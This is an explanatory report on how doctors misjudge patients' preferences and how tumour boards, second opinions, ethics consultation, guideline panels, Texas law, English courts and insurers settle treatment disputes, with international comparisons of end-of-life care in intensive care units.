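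The most striking figures Mulley and colleagues report come from a 2010 study of breast cancer. Doctors believed 71% of patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7% did. Among patients considering chemotherapy, doctors believed 96% would rate living as long as possible as a top priority, and 59% did.

The 71% may be the share of doctors who named keeping the breast as a priority for patients, which a doctor could do without believing that 71% of patients felt that way. A third result from the same study is a share of doctors, since it reports that no doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients considering reconstruction, while 35% of patients said it was. If the 71% is also a share of doctors, the two groups' priorities would still differ widely, but the gap would be weaker evidence of how often doctors misread an individual patient.

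A doctor can also be wrong about what patients in general want and still give an individual patient the treatment she wants. *Measuring decision quality* reports that 89% of 440 surveyed women who had recently had breast cancer had received treatment that matched their goals. However, the women described their goals after treatment and may have adjusted them to fit the operation they had. For chemotherapy, by contrast, Lee et al. (2014) found no association between patients' goals and the treatment they received, and most patients said that nobody had asked their preference.

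Doctors may misjudge patients' preferences in both directions. According to Mulley and colleagues, many elderly people with atrial fibrillation are far more wary of blood thinners than doctors imagine. The Canadian patients, however, tolerated more bleeding than the doctors did. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation* supports Mulley and colleagues' view, concluding that fewer patients would take the drugs based on their preferences alone than guidelines recommend. The inconvenience of the regular blood tests that warfarin requires may explain part of the conflict. In one earlier analysis that Devereaux and colleagues cite, nearly every patient who did not mind the monitoring preferred to take the drug.

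### Advanced pancreatic cancer

Comparing patients with their own doctors is a more direct test. Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, at ten Dutch hospitals with people whose pancreatic cancer had spread. Chemotherapy may extend these patients' short life expectancy, but it causes side effects and requires time in hospital. Supportive care treats the symptoms but not the cancer.

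The hospitals gave 227 patients a one-page summary of the options and access to an online decision aid. Most also had a few days to think before a second consultation. After using the aid, 59 patients stated a preference that Graus and colleagues could compare with that of the patient's oncologist.

| Patient preferred | Number of patients | Oncologist preferred something else |
|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX, an intensive four-drug chemotherapy | 27 | 2 (7%) |
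| NABGEM, a two-drug chemotherapy | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Supportive care only | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| All patients | 59 | 22 (37%) |

The overall figure is imprecise because there were so few patients (95% confidence interval 25% to 51%). Even the low end would probably have surprised the clinicians, since only 3% of those who completed a survey at the start believed that patients would more often choose something other than the clinician's preference.

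The 90% is partly a result of how patients entered the study. Oncologists were unlikely to offer the decision aid to patients they thought clearly needed supportive care alone. They mostly favoured chemotherapy for the rest, so any patient who wanted none was likely to disagree with them. Timing also matters, because Graus and colleagues recorded the oncologists' advice after the first consultation, but patients stated their preferences after time to read, think and talk to relatives. Some oncologists may also have named the chemotherapy they would advise if the patient decided to have any.

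Patients and oncologists may disagree partly about facts, since an oncologist may expect more from chemotherapy than a patient does. But the decision aid included survival figures and side effects for the options, so a lack of information does not obviously explain why ten people wanted to forgo chemotherapy.

### When patients refuse

Doctors are supposed to respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment. In Lithuania, a doctor who treats such a patient anyway can lose their licence or face prosecution. Čekanauskaitė, Lukošienė and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Patients' Refusal to Undergo Treatment*, asked 393 doctors in public hospitals what they would do about four patients who refused treatment. Doctors who would treat also gave their main reason, so we can calculate how many would override a refusal without citing the patient's lack of competence.

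| Patient | Would treat anyway | Share of these citing lack of competence | Share of all doctors who would treat for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 85 with gangrenous appendicitis, who sees no point in living since his last close relative died | 64% | 54% | 29% |
| Man of 52 with a burst appendix, restless, who says he will have surgery abroad | 73% | 81% | 14% |
| Woman of 35 with aggressive breast cancer, informed and counselled, who wants no interventions on her body | 30% | 41% | 17% |
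| Man of 26 who needs urgent bowel surgery and refuses blood as a Jehovah's Witness | 53% | 44% | 29% |

Čekanauskaitė and colleagues see strong paternalism in these answers. That judgment is too harsh on many of the doctors in the first two patients' cases, because the bereaved man might be depressed, the restless man would not listen to anyone, and the law protects a refusal only if the patient is able to decide.

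The case of the woman with breast cancer is a clearer test. Nothing in the description of her suggests that she cannot decide, but 48 doctors would have treated her despite her refusal, on the ground that she lacked competence. Some of them may have taken the refusal as evidence that she lacked it. If so, a disagreement about values would appear in her medical record as a lack of competence.

The Jehovah's Witness case is hard to interpret because the man refused blood rather than the operation, so a doctor who said yes might have meant operating without a transfusion. All of the answers also came from volunteers stating what they would do, and treating a struggling man against his will is much harder than saying you would. Still, the doctors clearly disagreed with each other. In the first case, 79% of those aged 44 or over said they would treat the man, compared with 50% of younger doctors.

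### What decision aids change

Better information might bring doctors and patients closer together. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants in *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024). The trials covered 71 decisions. People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. Using an aid during the consultation made it about a minute and a half longer.

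People who used a decision aid were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched what mattered to them. If 40 in 100 people did so with usual care, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. Cochrane rates this result as less certain than the ones about knowledge, since only 21 of the trials measured it. Some of the improvement may reflect better knowledge, because the choice had to be informed as well as match the person's values.

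People who used a decision aid regretted their decisions about as much as people who did not. This is odd if the aids save many people from treatments they do not want. Perhaps most of the mismatches between people's treatments and their preferences were minor, or people come to terms with whatever they chose.

The effect on patients' choices depends on the decision. Mulley and colleagues cite a trial in which the share of back pain patients choosing surgery fell from 47% to 32% among those with a slipped disc, but rose from 29% to 39% among those with a narrowed spinal canal. Both changes fit the evidence, because slipped discs usually get better without surgery and narrowed canals don't. In an observational study of men with enlarged prostates, 40% fewer preferred surgery once they knew about its sexual side effects. A randomised trial found a reduction of the same size and a British one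 found an increase, but both trials were too small to be conclusive. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which pools earlier reviews, reports that decision aids for cancer screening improved knowledge but had no significant effect on how many people went for screening.

Mulley and colleagues, one of whom received royalties from a distributor of decision aids, treat the size of such changes as a measure of how common preference misdiagnosis is. But patients can change their minds even when no one has misread their values. In a Toronto trial, the share of people with stable angina who preferred a procedure on their arteries fell from 75% to 58% after they used a decision aid. Most such patients wrongly believe that the procedure will lower their risk of a heart attack. Correcting this belief can change which treatment they choose, even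 if they still care about the same things.

### When relatives answer

An unconscious patient can't use a decision aid, so doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. To test how accurate relatives are, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to a patient and a relative separately, then compare the patient's choices with the relative's predictions. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 of these studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

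Patients' answers also change. Mulley and colleagues cite a study in which 13% more people with advanced cancer preferred to avoid a ventilator after watching a short video about life-sustaining treatment. So a wife who accurately remembers what her husband said last year could be wrong about what he would say now.

These results weaken the claim that families should decide because they know what the patient wants. Other reasons for letting them decide remain, such as a patient's wish to leave the decision to her daughter, whatever the daughter chooses. The error rate has also prompted proposals for software to predict an incapacitated patient's wishes.

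### Do doctors supply the facts and patients the values?

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter version of Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn's report, written for doctors, describes the doctor as generally the expert on medicine and the patient as the expert on his or her priorities. This is a useful reminder for a surgeon who assumes that every patient fears cancer as much as he does, but the two roles overlap more than the paper suggests.

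Doctors have to decide which facts to mention. A urologist who doesn't mention sexual dysfunction has in effect given it zero weight on the patient's behalf. The wording also matters. "Ninety in a hundred survive" and "ten in a hundred die" state the same fact, but Yu and colleagues warn that framing and context can affect people's answers in utility studies.

Patients supply facts too. Mulley and colleagues describe someone with early diabetes who is eager to diet but has never been keen on exercise. How well an exercise plan will work depends on how likely he is to keep to it, and he knows more about that than his doctor does.

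The hardest problem for this division of labour is that many patients do not yet have settled values for a doctor to discover. In the Canadian interviews, patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra bleeds to prevent 8 strokes with warfarin, or about 2.2 bleeds per stroke. To prevent 3 strokes with aspirin, they would accept 14.7, or about 4.9 per stroke. A patient with a fixed view of how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke should give roughly the same ratio both times. Some of the difference may come from the inconvenience of warfarin, and some from the interview's limit of 22 extra bleeds, which about half of the patients reached. But the patients may also have been working out their answers during the interview.

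Past decisions can also influence preferences. Devereaux and colleagues describe a study in which people already taking warfarin needed a smaller benefit to justify it than people who were not. They may have started the drug because they feared strokes more, or they may have come to value what they had already chosen. Devereaux and colleagues suspected the second, so they excluded anyone who had ever taken warfarin from their own study. The method of asking matters too. Another group of researchers calculated patients' treatment thresholds in two ways, and the two methods led to different recommendations.

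"Diagnosis" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what a doctor does with preferences, since it suggests that they already exist and only need to be found, like a tumour. A doctor who explains the options and asks what matters is often helping the patient form a view. However well she does this, she will have some influence on that view.

Appealing to what a patient would want if fully informed also needs care. Mulley and colleagues say that even a clearly stated preference is not conclusive, because the patient may not understand what it implies. That is reasonable if the doctor explains more and then accepts the patient's answer. But a doctor determined to operate on the Lithuanian woman with breast cancer could use the same argument, and it would be hard to prove him wrong about what she would have chosen if fully informed.

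### Agreement, or a decision about who decides

Shared decision-making might lead doctors and patients to agree, or it might only determine whose preference is followed. In the Dutch study, 91% of patients who preferred FOLFIRINOX received it, but only 44% of those who preferred supportive care ended up with supportive care alone. Every patient whose clinician preferred supportive care received it. Some patients may have changed their minds at the second consultation, and others who wanted chemotherapy may have become too ill for it. But doctors and patients also have different powers, because a patient can refuse chemotherapy but cannot make a doctor prescribe it. An oncologist who opposes chemotherapy can therefore rule it out alone, while one who favors it may be able to persuade an opposed patient to reconsider.

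In the Cochrane trials, decision aids reduced by 28% the share of people who left the decision to the clinician. This changed who decided, but the trials' main outcomes do not include whether doctors and patients came to weigh benefits and harms in the same way.

George and his urologist may not need to agree about how bad the outcomes are in order to agree on a plan. She might mind urinary symptoms far more than sexual dysfunction and choose surgery for herself in his position. She can still agree that George should wait, because she accepts that this decision should depend on his weights rather than hers.

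This arrangement becomes harder when a patient asks, "What would you do?" If the urologist answers literally, George will get a recommendation based on her own priorities. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* advises doctors to check that they understand the patient's priorities and then recommend the treatment that fits those priorities. George can leave the choice to his urologist and still get the treatment that suits him, but only if she has found out how much he would mind each outcome.

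## How hospitals, guideline panels, insurers and courts settle disagreement

George and his urologist could disagree about the outcomes and still settle on a plan, because both accepted that the decision was his. In many disputes the parties also disagree about who should decide, or the patient is unconscious, or somebody else is paying. Hospitals, professional bodies, insurers and courts have procedures for reaching a decision in such cases.

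| Procedure | Who takes part | What ends the dispute | What happens to the losing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board | Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, nurses | The meeting makes a recommendation | It often leaves no trace, but the patient can still decline |
| Second opinion | The patient and another doctor | The patient chooses | The patient can return to either doctor |
| Ethics consultation | A consultant or committee, staff, sometimes the family | Usually advice that binds nobody | Its holders may ignore the advice |
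| Guideline panel | Clinicians, experts on evidence, sometimes patients | Consensus or a vote | It may weaken the recommendation or prevail on another panel |
| Texas life-support review | A hospital committee, the doctor, the family | The committee's ruling, then a 25-day period | The family can look for another hospital |
| English court | A judge, the hospital, the family, someone representing the patient | A ruling on the patient's best interests | The loser can try to appeal, then must comply |
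| Insurer review | The insurer's reviewers, the clinician, the patient | The insurer's decision, subject to appeal | The patient appeals, pays or goes without |

### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which specialists discuss cancer patients and recommend a treatment for each. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies from 16 countries. The share of patients whose treatment plan changed at the meeting ranged from 10.6% in a study of lung cancer to 72.2% in a study where most changes followed a second review of the scans.

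That range depends partly on what counts as a change. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* compared surgeons' own plans for 216 patients with what the board recommended. The board kept 38.4% of the plans, added something such as chemotherapy before the operation to 36.6%, and replaced 25.0%. It therefore changed 25.0% of the plans if only replacements count, or 61.6% if additions count too.

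Most of these changes probably come from disagreements about facts, since the usual reasons are a re-read scan, a further test or doubts about whether the patient is fit for surgery. A meeting of specialists is better suited to catching a misread scan than to finding out that the patient dreads chemotherapy. In one study that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed, staff mentioned non-medical information in fewer than 10% of case discussions. In another, surgeons did 47% of the talking, while specialist nurses and coordinators, who may know the patient best, did 1% to 4% each.

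Patients' values tend to be considered only after the board has made its recommendation. Doctors carry out between 64% and 96% of boards' recommendations, and in the most recent studies the most common reason for not following one is that the patient wanted something else. Patients' ability to refuse corrects some of the board's mistakes about their preferences. But a patient who hears only that "the board recommends surgery" doesn't know whether everyone agreed or the oncologist argued against it. One of the reviewed studies recommends that boards write their disagreements down, which would give patients a better idea of how much choice they have.

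The order of the agenda may matter too. In the second half of meetings, interruptions and unfinished sentences roughly doubled, and chatter and laughter rose more than sixfold. At hospitals with heavy caseloads, surgeons contributed less to discussions of ovarian cancer, and fewer of those patients had surgery. Differences between the hospitals' patients could explain this, but a recommendation that depends on how many other patients were on the list would be hard to defend, whatever one's values.

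Doubt can also remain after a group decision. At one cancer centre, a second meeting of specialists from a single discipline reviewed the tumour board's decisions over 12 years. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion and its impact* reports major changes in about 9% of 30,183 decisions. These figures measure how much influence a meeting has, but researchers know much less about whether patients do better as a result.

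### Second opinions

A patient who doubts a recommendation can ask another doctor. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) found that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 5% to 69% of cases, depending on the study. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* is more informative because it separates major differences from minor ones. Among 470 patients who had not started treatment, the two opinions were identical for 54.7%, differed only in minor ways for 16.2% and differed in a major way for 29.1%. Outside cancer care, *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* found that the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis for 50–57% of patients and changed it for 13–15%.

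People seek second opinions more often when a case is complicated or they distrust the first doctor, so these rates may exaggerate how often two doctors would disagree about an ordinary patient. But doctors' politeness may lower the rates. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who said they avoided mentioning small differences to protect their relationship with the colleague who had seen the patient first. A patient might then mistake what is partly politeness for independent agreement.

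If the opinions differ, the patient has to choose between them. This works well when both doctors expect the same results but value them differently, because the patient can then decide by their own values. It works badly when the doctors disagree about what a biopsy shows, because the patient usually can't tell which one is right. The second opinion isn't necessarily the better one, although in a German study Jahanzeb reviewed, it improved the care plan for 57% of patients with breast or gynaecological cancer.

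Access to second opinions is uneven. Benbassat (2019), in *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities*, reports that doctors are less likely to tell old or poorly educated patients that they could seek one. These patients would often find it hardest to challenge a doctor alone.

In England and New Zealand, the law requires a second, independent doctor to approve some psychiatric treatments for patients under compulsory care. English guidance allows no appeal against that doctor's decision. *Lessons from export to New Zealand of the second opinion appointed doctor* points out that New Zealand's law requires approval from "a" second-opinion doctor, wording that may allow a psychiatrist who gets a refusal to ask another. In two of 11 cases where the first reviewer had not fully approved the treatment, further second opinions followed, and some of the clinicians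 disagreed about whether the first refusal had been final.

The wording matters because a psychiatrist who could ask up to three reviewers would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting approval if each reviewer independently had a 40% chance of approving the treatment. The same calculation applies to the dissensus rule, under which one doctor's support is enough. But Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to give families more choice, whereas here the psychiatrist gets the extra chances, and the patient may be the one objecting.

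### Ethics consultation

When staff or relatives cannot resolve a moral question, many hospitals can call in an ethics consultant or committee. Some consultants only help people talk to each other, while others recommend what to do. In most hospitals, the doctor and the patient or family still make the decision.

The best-known trial of ethics consultation, published in 2003, involved 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals whose care involved a conflict over values. Nanavaty summarises the results in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent on average 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 in the other group, and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Consultation didn't affect how many patients died, and relatives said the consultant had not pressed them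 into a decision. A pooled estimate in *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units* also shows intensive care stays about 1.2 days shorter, with no effect on mortality.

Counting fewer days of life support as a success is a value judgement. A son who wanted his mother to have every possible day might see those three days as a loss. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 48 studies and found no standard set of outcomes. They note that intensive care societies recommend consultation to prevent inappropriate treatment, but that consultants also serve patients and families, who may have other values. How well a service resolves disagreement is difficult to measure when people disagree about what a good resolution would be.

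Ethics consultation also depends on someone asking for it, and in more than half of American hospitals, patients and families never do. Nurses notice more conflict in intensive care than doctors do, especially within the team, according to Studdert and Mello (2003). Yet *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests among physicians, advance practice providers* describes a survey at one teaching hospital in which nurses gave the service the lowest median rating for effectiveness, 61 out of 100, compared with 71 from physicians. Staff who wouldn't call again said that the advice varied in quality and lacked specific recommendations, and some disagreed with what the consultant had recommended.

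### Guideline panels

A guideline panel tries to settle a question for thousands of patients at once. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, so it should hold under almost any plausible weighting of benefit and harm. A conditional one means that most would want it but many would not, because the choice depends on that weighting. The clinician should then help each patient decide.

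Panels usually look for consensus and vote if they can't find it. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that writes guidance on severe infection, used explicit voting rules for its 2008 guideline. The panel could recommend a treatment only if at least half of its members favoured it and fewer than a fifth preferred the alternative. It could make the recommendation strong only if at least 70% endorsed it as strong. A sizeable minority could therefore lose the vote on the treatment and still get the recommendation downgraded to conditional, so that doctors would know reasonable people may choose differently.

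More than half of the strong recommendations that the World Health Organization issued between 2007 and 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE permits this in special circumstances, such as when a treatment might work against an otherwise fatal disease. Outside those circumstances, a strong recommendation based on such evidence hides the panel's own values, because a panel that doesn't know how large the benefit is can't be confident that almost every patient would think it worth the harm.

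Panels can also disagree with each other. In April 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74. The following month its Canadian counterpart issued draft recommendations. It conditionally advised against routine screening for women in their forties, but said that any woman who wanted a mammogram after hearing about its benefits and harms should be able to have one.

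Some of this conflict is about evidence, since the American panel relied heavily on computer models and a recent rise in breast cancer among younger women. But neither panel denied that screening prevents some deaths or that it causes many false alarms. For a woman of 42 who knows what she wants, the two recommendations could lead to the same result. The difference matters more for women with no firm view, because most will probably follow their health system's default.

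### "Potentially inappropriate" treatment

Doctors and families sometimes disagree about whether to keep a patient alive. Doctors used to be able to end the argument by calling a treatment "futile", which sounds like a medical finding but often meant that the doctor did not think the result was worth having. In 2015, five American and European intensive care and chest medicine societies proposed reserving "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their physical aim (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement*). If a treatment might work but clinicians believe that other ethical considerations justify refusing it, the societies recommend calling it "potentially inappropriate".

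Under the statement, clinicians should begin with good communication and early expert help. If the dispute continues, the hospital should review it, look for another institution willing to give the treatment, and allow the family an outside review. If there isn't time for every step, clinicians who are highly certain that a request falls outside accepted practice may refuse it, with as much oversight as the situation allows. Truog, who helped write the case for dissensus, also co-wrote this statement. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since in both, reasonable doctors are expected to differ and a family may look for one who agrees with them.

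The new term makes the value judgement visible but does not remove it. *Perceived potentially inappropriate treatment in the PICU* notes that whether a treatment meets the definition is a matter of perception. The physician Laura Petrillo welcomed the greater openness but pointed out that doctors vary considerably in what they regard as "accepted practice", the phrase that allows them to refuse treatment in an emergency. She also doubted that families often ask for a ventilator by name. More often, doctors start one in an emergency and the disagreement is about when to stop it.

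Many disputes never reach a formal process. Clinicians interviewed for *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions* expected a formal process to damage relations with the family and feared lawsuits or press attention. They also thought it would work only with a united team and support from administrators. Some doctors instead announce a plan without inviting objections, decline to offer a treatment or never mention it. This avoids confrontation, but families can't appeal a decision they haven't been told about.

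### Texas

Texas gives hospitals an unusually definite procedure for ending these disputes. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) amended the procedure and sets out its steps. The procedure applies to patients who can't make or communicate decisions.

1. The attending doctor refuses a request for life-sustaining treatment, and an ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The doctor may not sit on the committee, and treatment continues during the review.
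2. The family gets at least seven days' notice of the meeting (the earlier law required 48 hours). They may attend, bring a lawyer or another doctor, and explain their request. The committee then deliberates without the family or the treating clinicians.
3. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the family gets written reasons and the hospital helps them look for another provider.
4. Treatment continues for 25 days after the family receives formal notice, up from ten under the old law. If a hospital is more likely to accept the patient after an operation to insert a breathing or feeding tube, the doctors must normally perform it first, and the 25 days start afterwards.
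5. If nobody has taken the patient by then, the hospital may stop life support, though not pain relief.

A judge can extend the deadline only if there is a reasonable expectation that a willing provider will be found in the extra time. The decision does not depend on whether the patient ought to stay alive. The family's view therefore prevails if they can find a hospital that shares it. Otherwise, the first hospital can act on its own view.

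The law contains some moral judgements. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life, but it may consider whether treatment causes severe pain "not outweighed by the benefit". Comparing pain with the benefit of staying alive seems to require some view of what that life is like. The law is also lopsided. If the family wants to stop treatment and the doctor refuses, the law provides for a review and help with a transfer, but sets no deadline after which the doctor must give way.

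The groups behind the 2023 bill had very different aims. *SUPPORT HB 3162*, published by the Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops, lists Texas Right to Life, the state's hospital and medical associations, and a coalition for people with disabilities among the supporters. The Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* describes eight months of negotiations and says all the advocacy groups involved had come to the table for the first time in 20 years. They still disagreed about the underlying question. One supporter quoted in The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increases hospital notice before removing patients from life support* (2023) said that 25 days' notice "is not anywhere close to where we want to be".

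Hospitals must now report their use of the process. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports between September and December 2023, but hospitals have 180 days to file, so even a case that began on the first day of the new law might not have been reported until 2024. Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) finds that almost no hospitals have used the process in later years either. It suggests four explanations: staff and families settle the disputes informally, families give in because they expect to lose, doctors give in to avoid trouble, or hospitals fail to report. The number of reported cases does not show whether disputes are being settled informally, which would be good, or families are giving up, which would not.

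### Charlie Gard and the best-interests test

English courts decide the substance of the dispute. For a child, the judge asks what is in the child's best interests, starting from a strong presumption in favour of preserving life and weighing medical and emotional considerations. The judge considers the parents' opinion but isn't bound by it. For an adult who can't make the decision, the judge must also consider the patient's past wishes, feelings and values. A court can rule that withdrawing treatment is lawful, but it won't order doctors to give treatment against their clinical judgement.

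Charlie Gard was born in August 2016 with a rare inherited disease that damages the cells' energy supply. By October he was on a ventilator at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. His muscles were failing, and the disease was damaging his brain. His parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, learned that an American neurologist was willing to try an experimental treatment called nucleoside therapy. No one had given it to a patient with Charlie's form of the disease. The hospital's doctors considered trying it in January 2017, but after he had a series of seizures they concluded that the treatment would prolong his suffering with no realistic chance of success. The parents raised more than £1.3 million to take him to the United States, and the hospital went to court.

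Parker writes that members of the clinical team held different opinions, but the High Court heard more agreement. In April 2017 Mr Justice Francis noted that the British team, the doctors who gave second opinions and even the consultant instructed by the parents all thought further treatment futile. The main medical dissent came from the American neurologist, who had not yet examined Charlie. He accepted that the therapy was unlikely to help but was still prepared to try it. The 2015 American definitions would class a treatment with a very small chance of working as "potentially inappropriate" rather than "futile".

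The judge ruled that doctors could lawfully withdraw ventilation. On appeal, the parents' lawyers argued that when parents have found a doctor willing to treat their child, a court should overrule them only if their choice would cause the child significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, and by the end of June the UK Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights had declined to intervene. In July, several specialists claimed to have new evidence, so the hospital asked the High Court to reconsider the case. The American neurologist flew to London and examined Charlie, and new scans showed severe muscle damage. On 24 July the parents gave up their case, saying it was too late for the treatment to work. The hospital disputed that it would have worked earlier. Charlie died four days later, a week before his first birthday.

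Even the later version of the dissensus rule, which covers giving treatment, would not have clearly decided the case. The American neurologist was willing to treat Charlie, but he worked in another country, and the rule requires a willing member of the treating team. Before they wrote their book together, Wilkinson and Savulescu had publicly taken opposite sides on whether Charlie should have the treatment.

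The court gave the parents a hearing, an independent decision-maker and published reasons, but the case took five months from the hospital's application to its end, and Charlie stayed on the ventilator throughout. If the doctors were right, the delay prolonged his suffering, and if his parents were right, it used up whatever chance he had.

### Insurers

An insurer can block a treatment by refusing to pay for it. In the United States, many plans require clinicians to get the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. The insurer's reviewers compare the request with its coverage rules. If they refuse, the clinician can usually argue the case with one of the insurer's doctors, and the patient can appeal, first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer.

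Some insurers' refusals protect patients from useless treatment and keep premiums down for everyone else. But an insurer also saves money when it refuses useful treatment, so its decisions reflect its financial interest as well as its judgement about the patient.

In 2023 the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans refused about 3.2 million requests for coverage in full or in part, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Patients or clinicians appealed against only 11.7% of these refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged. About 300,000 of the appeals (81.7%) succeeded at least partly.

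The appeal results don't show that four in five refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed because the clinician has added missing paperwork. Federal inspectors examined a sample of refused requests from June 2019 and judged that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. Even at that rate, 3.2 million refusals would include more than 400,000 mistakes, and most of the patients affected would never have appealed.

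Patients have sued several insurers over the use of algorithms in these decisions. In one lawsuit, filed in 2023, the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of cutting nursing care short based on a program, nH Predict, that predicts how long patients will need it. The company says it uses the program to help plan care, not to decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed. Another lawsuit concerns Cigna. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that account.

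The Cigna allegations show why a law that only requires a doctor's signature isn't enough. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, taking the patient's own circumstances into account. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. A regulator would still have trouble distinguishing a doctor who thought about a case from one who glanced at it and agreed with the software.

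These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans. Medicare Advantage plans also fall mainly under federal rules, which since January 2026 have required them to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and most others within seven days. In the same month, traditional Medicare began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain services. The companies earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to seek more refusals, although a clinician must make any refusal.

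### Do these procedures need shared values?

The Texas coalition is good evidence that people can support a procedure without agreeing about the outcomes. A bishop and a hospital lawyer may disagree about when life support should end, yet both can prefer a fixed set of steps to an unpredictable dispute. Procedures may work because they require so little of the people who use them. A family, for example, can look for another hospital without agreeing with the first hospital's committee.

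The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness", at first with insurers in mind. It requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and the reasons for them, use only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, allow appeals, and enforce these conditions. People can accept this process while disagreeing about how to weigh one patient's needs against another's, but it assumes that they all want terms they can justify to each other, because someone who cared only about winning would have no reason to accept a decision that went against them.

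The Texas law keeps the attending doctor off the committee and requires reasons for decisions. Neither requirement would be needed if all that mattered were getting a decision. The Brazilian medical council's rules on intensive care come closer to treating a decision as enough. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* reports that these rules leave admission to the intensive care doctor, even though experts often disagree about who should be admitted, and set out no way for a doctor or family who objects to appeal.

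So the procedures need some agreement, but it can be much narrower than agreement about treatment. Compliance is weak evidence of that agreement. A family may stop arguing because it had a fair hearing, because it can't afford a lawyer or because it expects the hospital to win. A better test would be whether people who lose still regard the procedure as fair, and whether the same groups keep losing. Texas collects each patient's race, sex, age group and insurance status for this process, but publishes the breakdown for a given year only if hospitals have filed at least ten reports.

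## Comparisons between countries and cultures

In Texas, a hospital can end life support over a family's objection after 25 days, while an English hospital in the same dispute has to persuade a judge. Differences in laws, wealth, the supply of beds and patients' prognoses can each change what doctors do, so this contrast doesn't necessarily mean that Texans and the English value life differently.

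### Dying in intensive care

*End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises the Ethicus study, published in 2003, which recorded how patients died in 37 intensive care units in 17 European countries. The units admitted 31,417 patients, and the researchers followed the 4,248 who died or had life-sustaining treatment limited. Doctors can withhold a treatment, for example by deciding in advance not to attempt resuscitation, or withdraw one that has already begun, such as a ventilator. Across countries, the share of these patients who had treatment withheld ranged from 16% to 70%, and the share who had it withdrawn ranged from 5% to 69%. Between 5% and 48% died after a failed resuscitation, with no limit on their treatment.

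Ethicus-2 repeated the exercise in 2015–2016 with 199 intensive care units in 36 countries. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covers 12,850 patients who died or had treatment limited.

| Region | Patients | Treatment withdrawn | Died after failed resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 2,305 | 52.8% | 3.7% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 541 | 45.7% | 4.3% |
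| Latin America | 571 | 5.8% | 28.0% |
| Africa | 162 | 13.0% | 65.4% |

These are enormous differences, although almost all of the African patients came from just two units.

### Is practice converging?

*Changes in End-of-Life Practices in European Intensive Care Units* (2019) compared the same 22 units in 1999–2000 and 2015–2016. It found that doctors limited treatment for 68% of the patients studied in the first period and 90% in the second, with the steepest rise in southern Europe.

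| Region | Any limit on treatment | Treatment withdrawn | Died after failed resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe (4 units) | 82% → 94% | 36% → 44% | 14% → 4% |
| Central Europe (6 units) | 71% → 90% | 27% → 43% | 21% → 7% |
| Southern Europe (12 units) | 60% → 86% | 18% → 25% | 28% → 6% |

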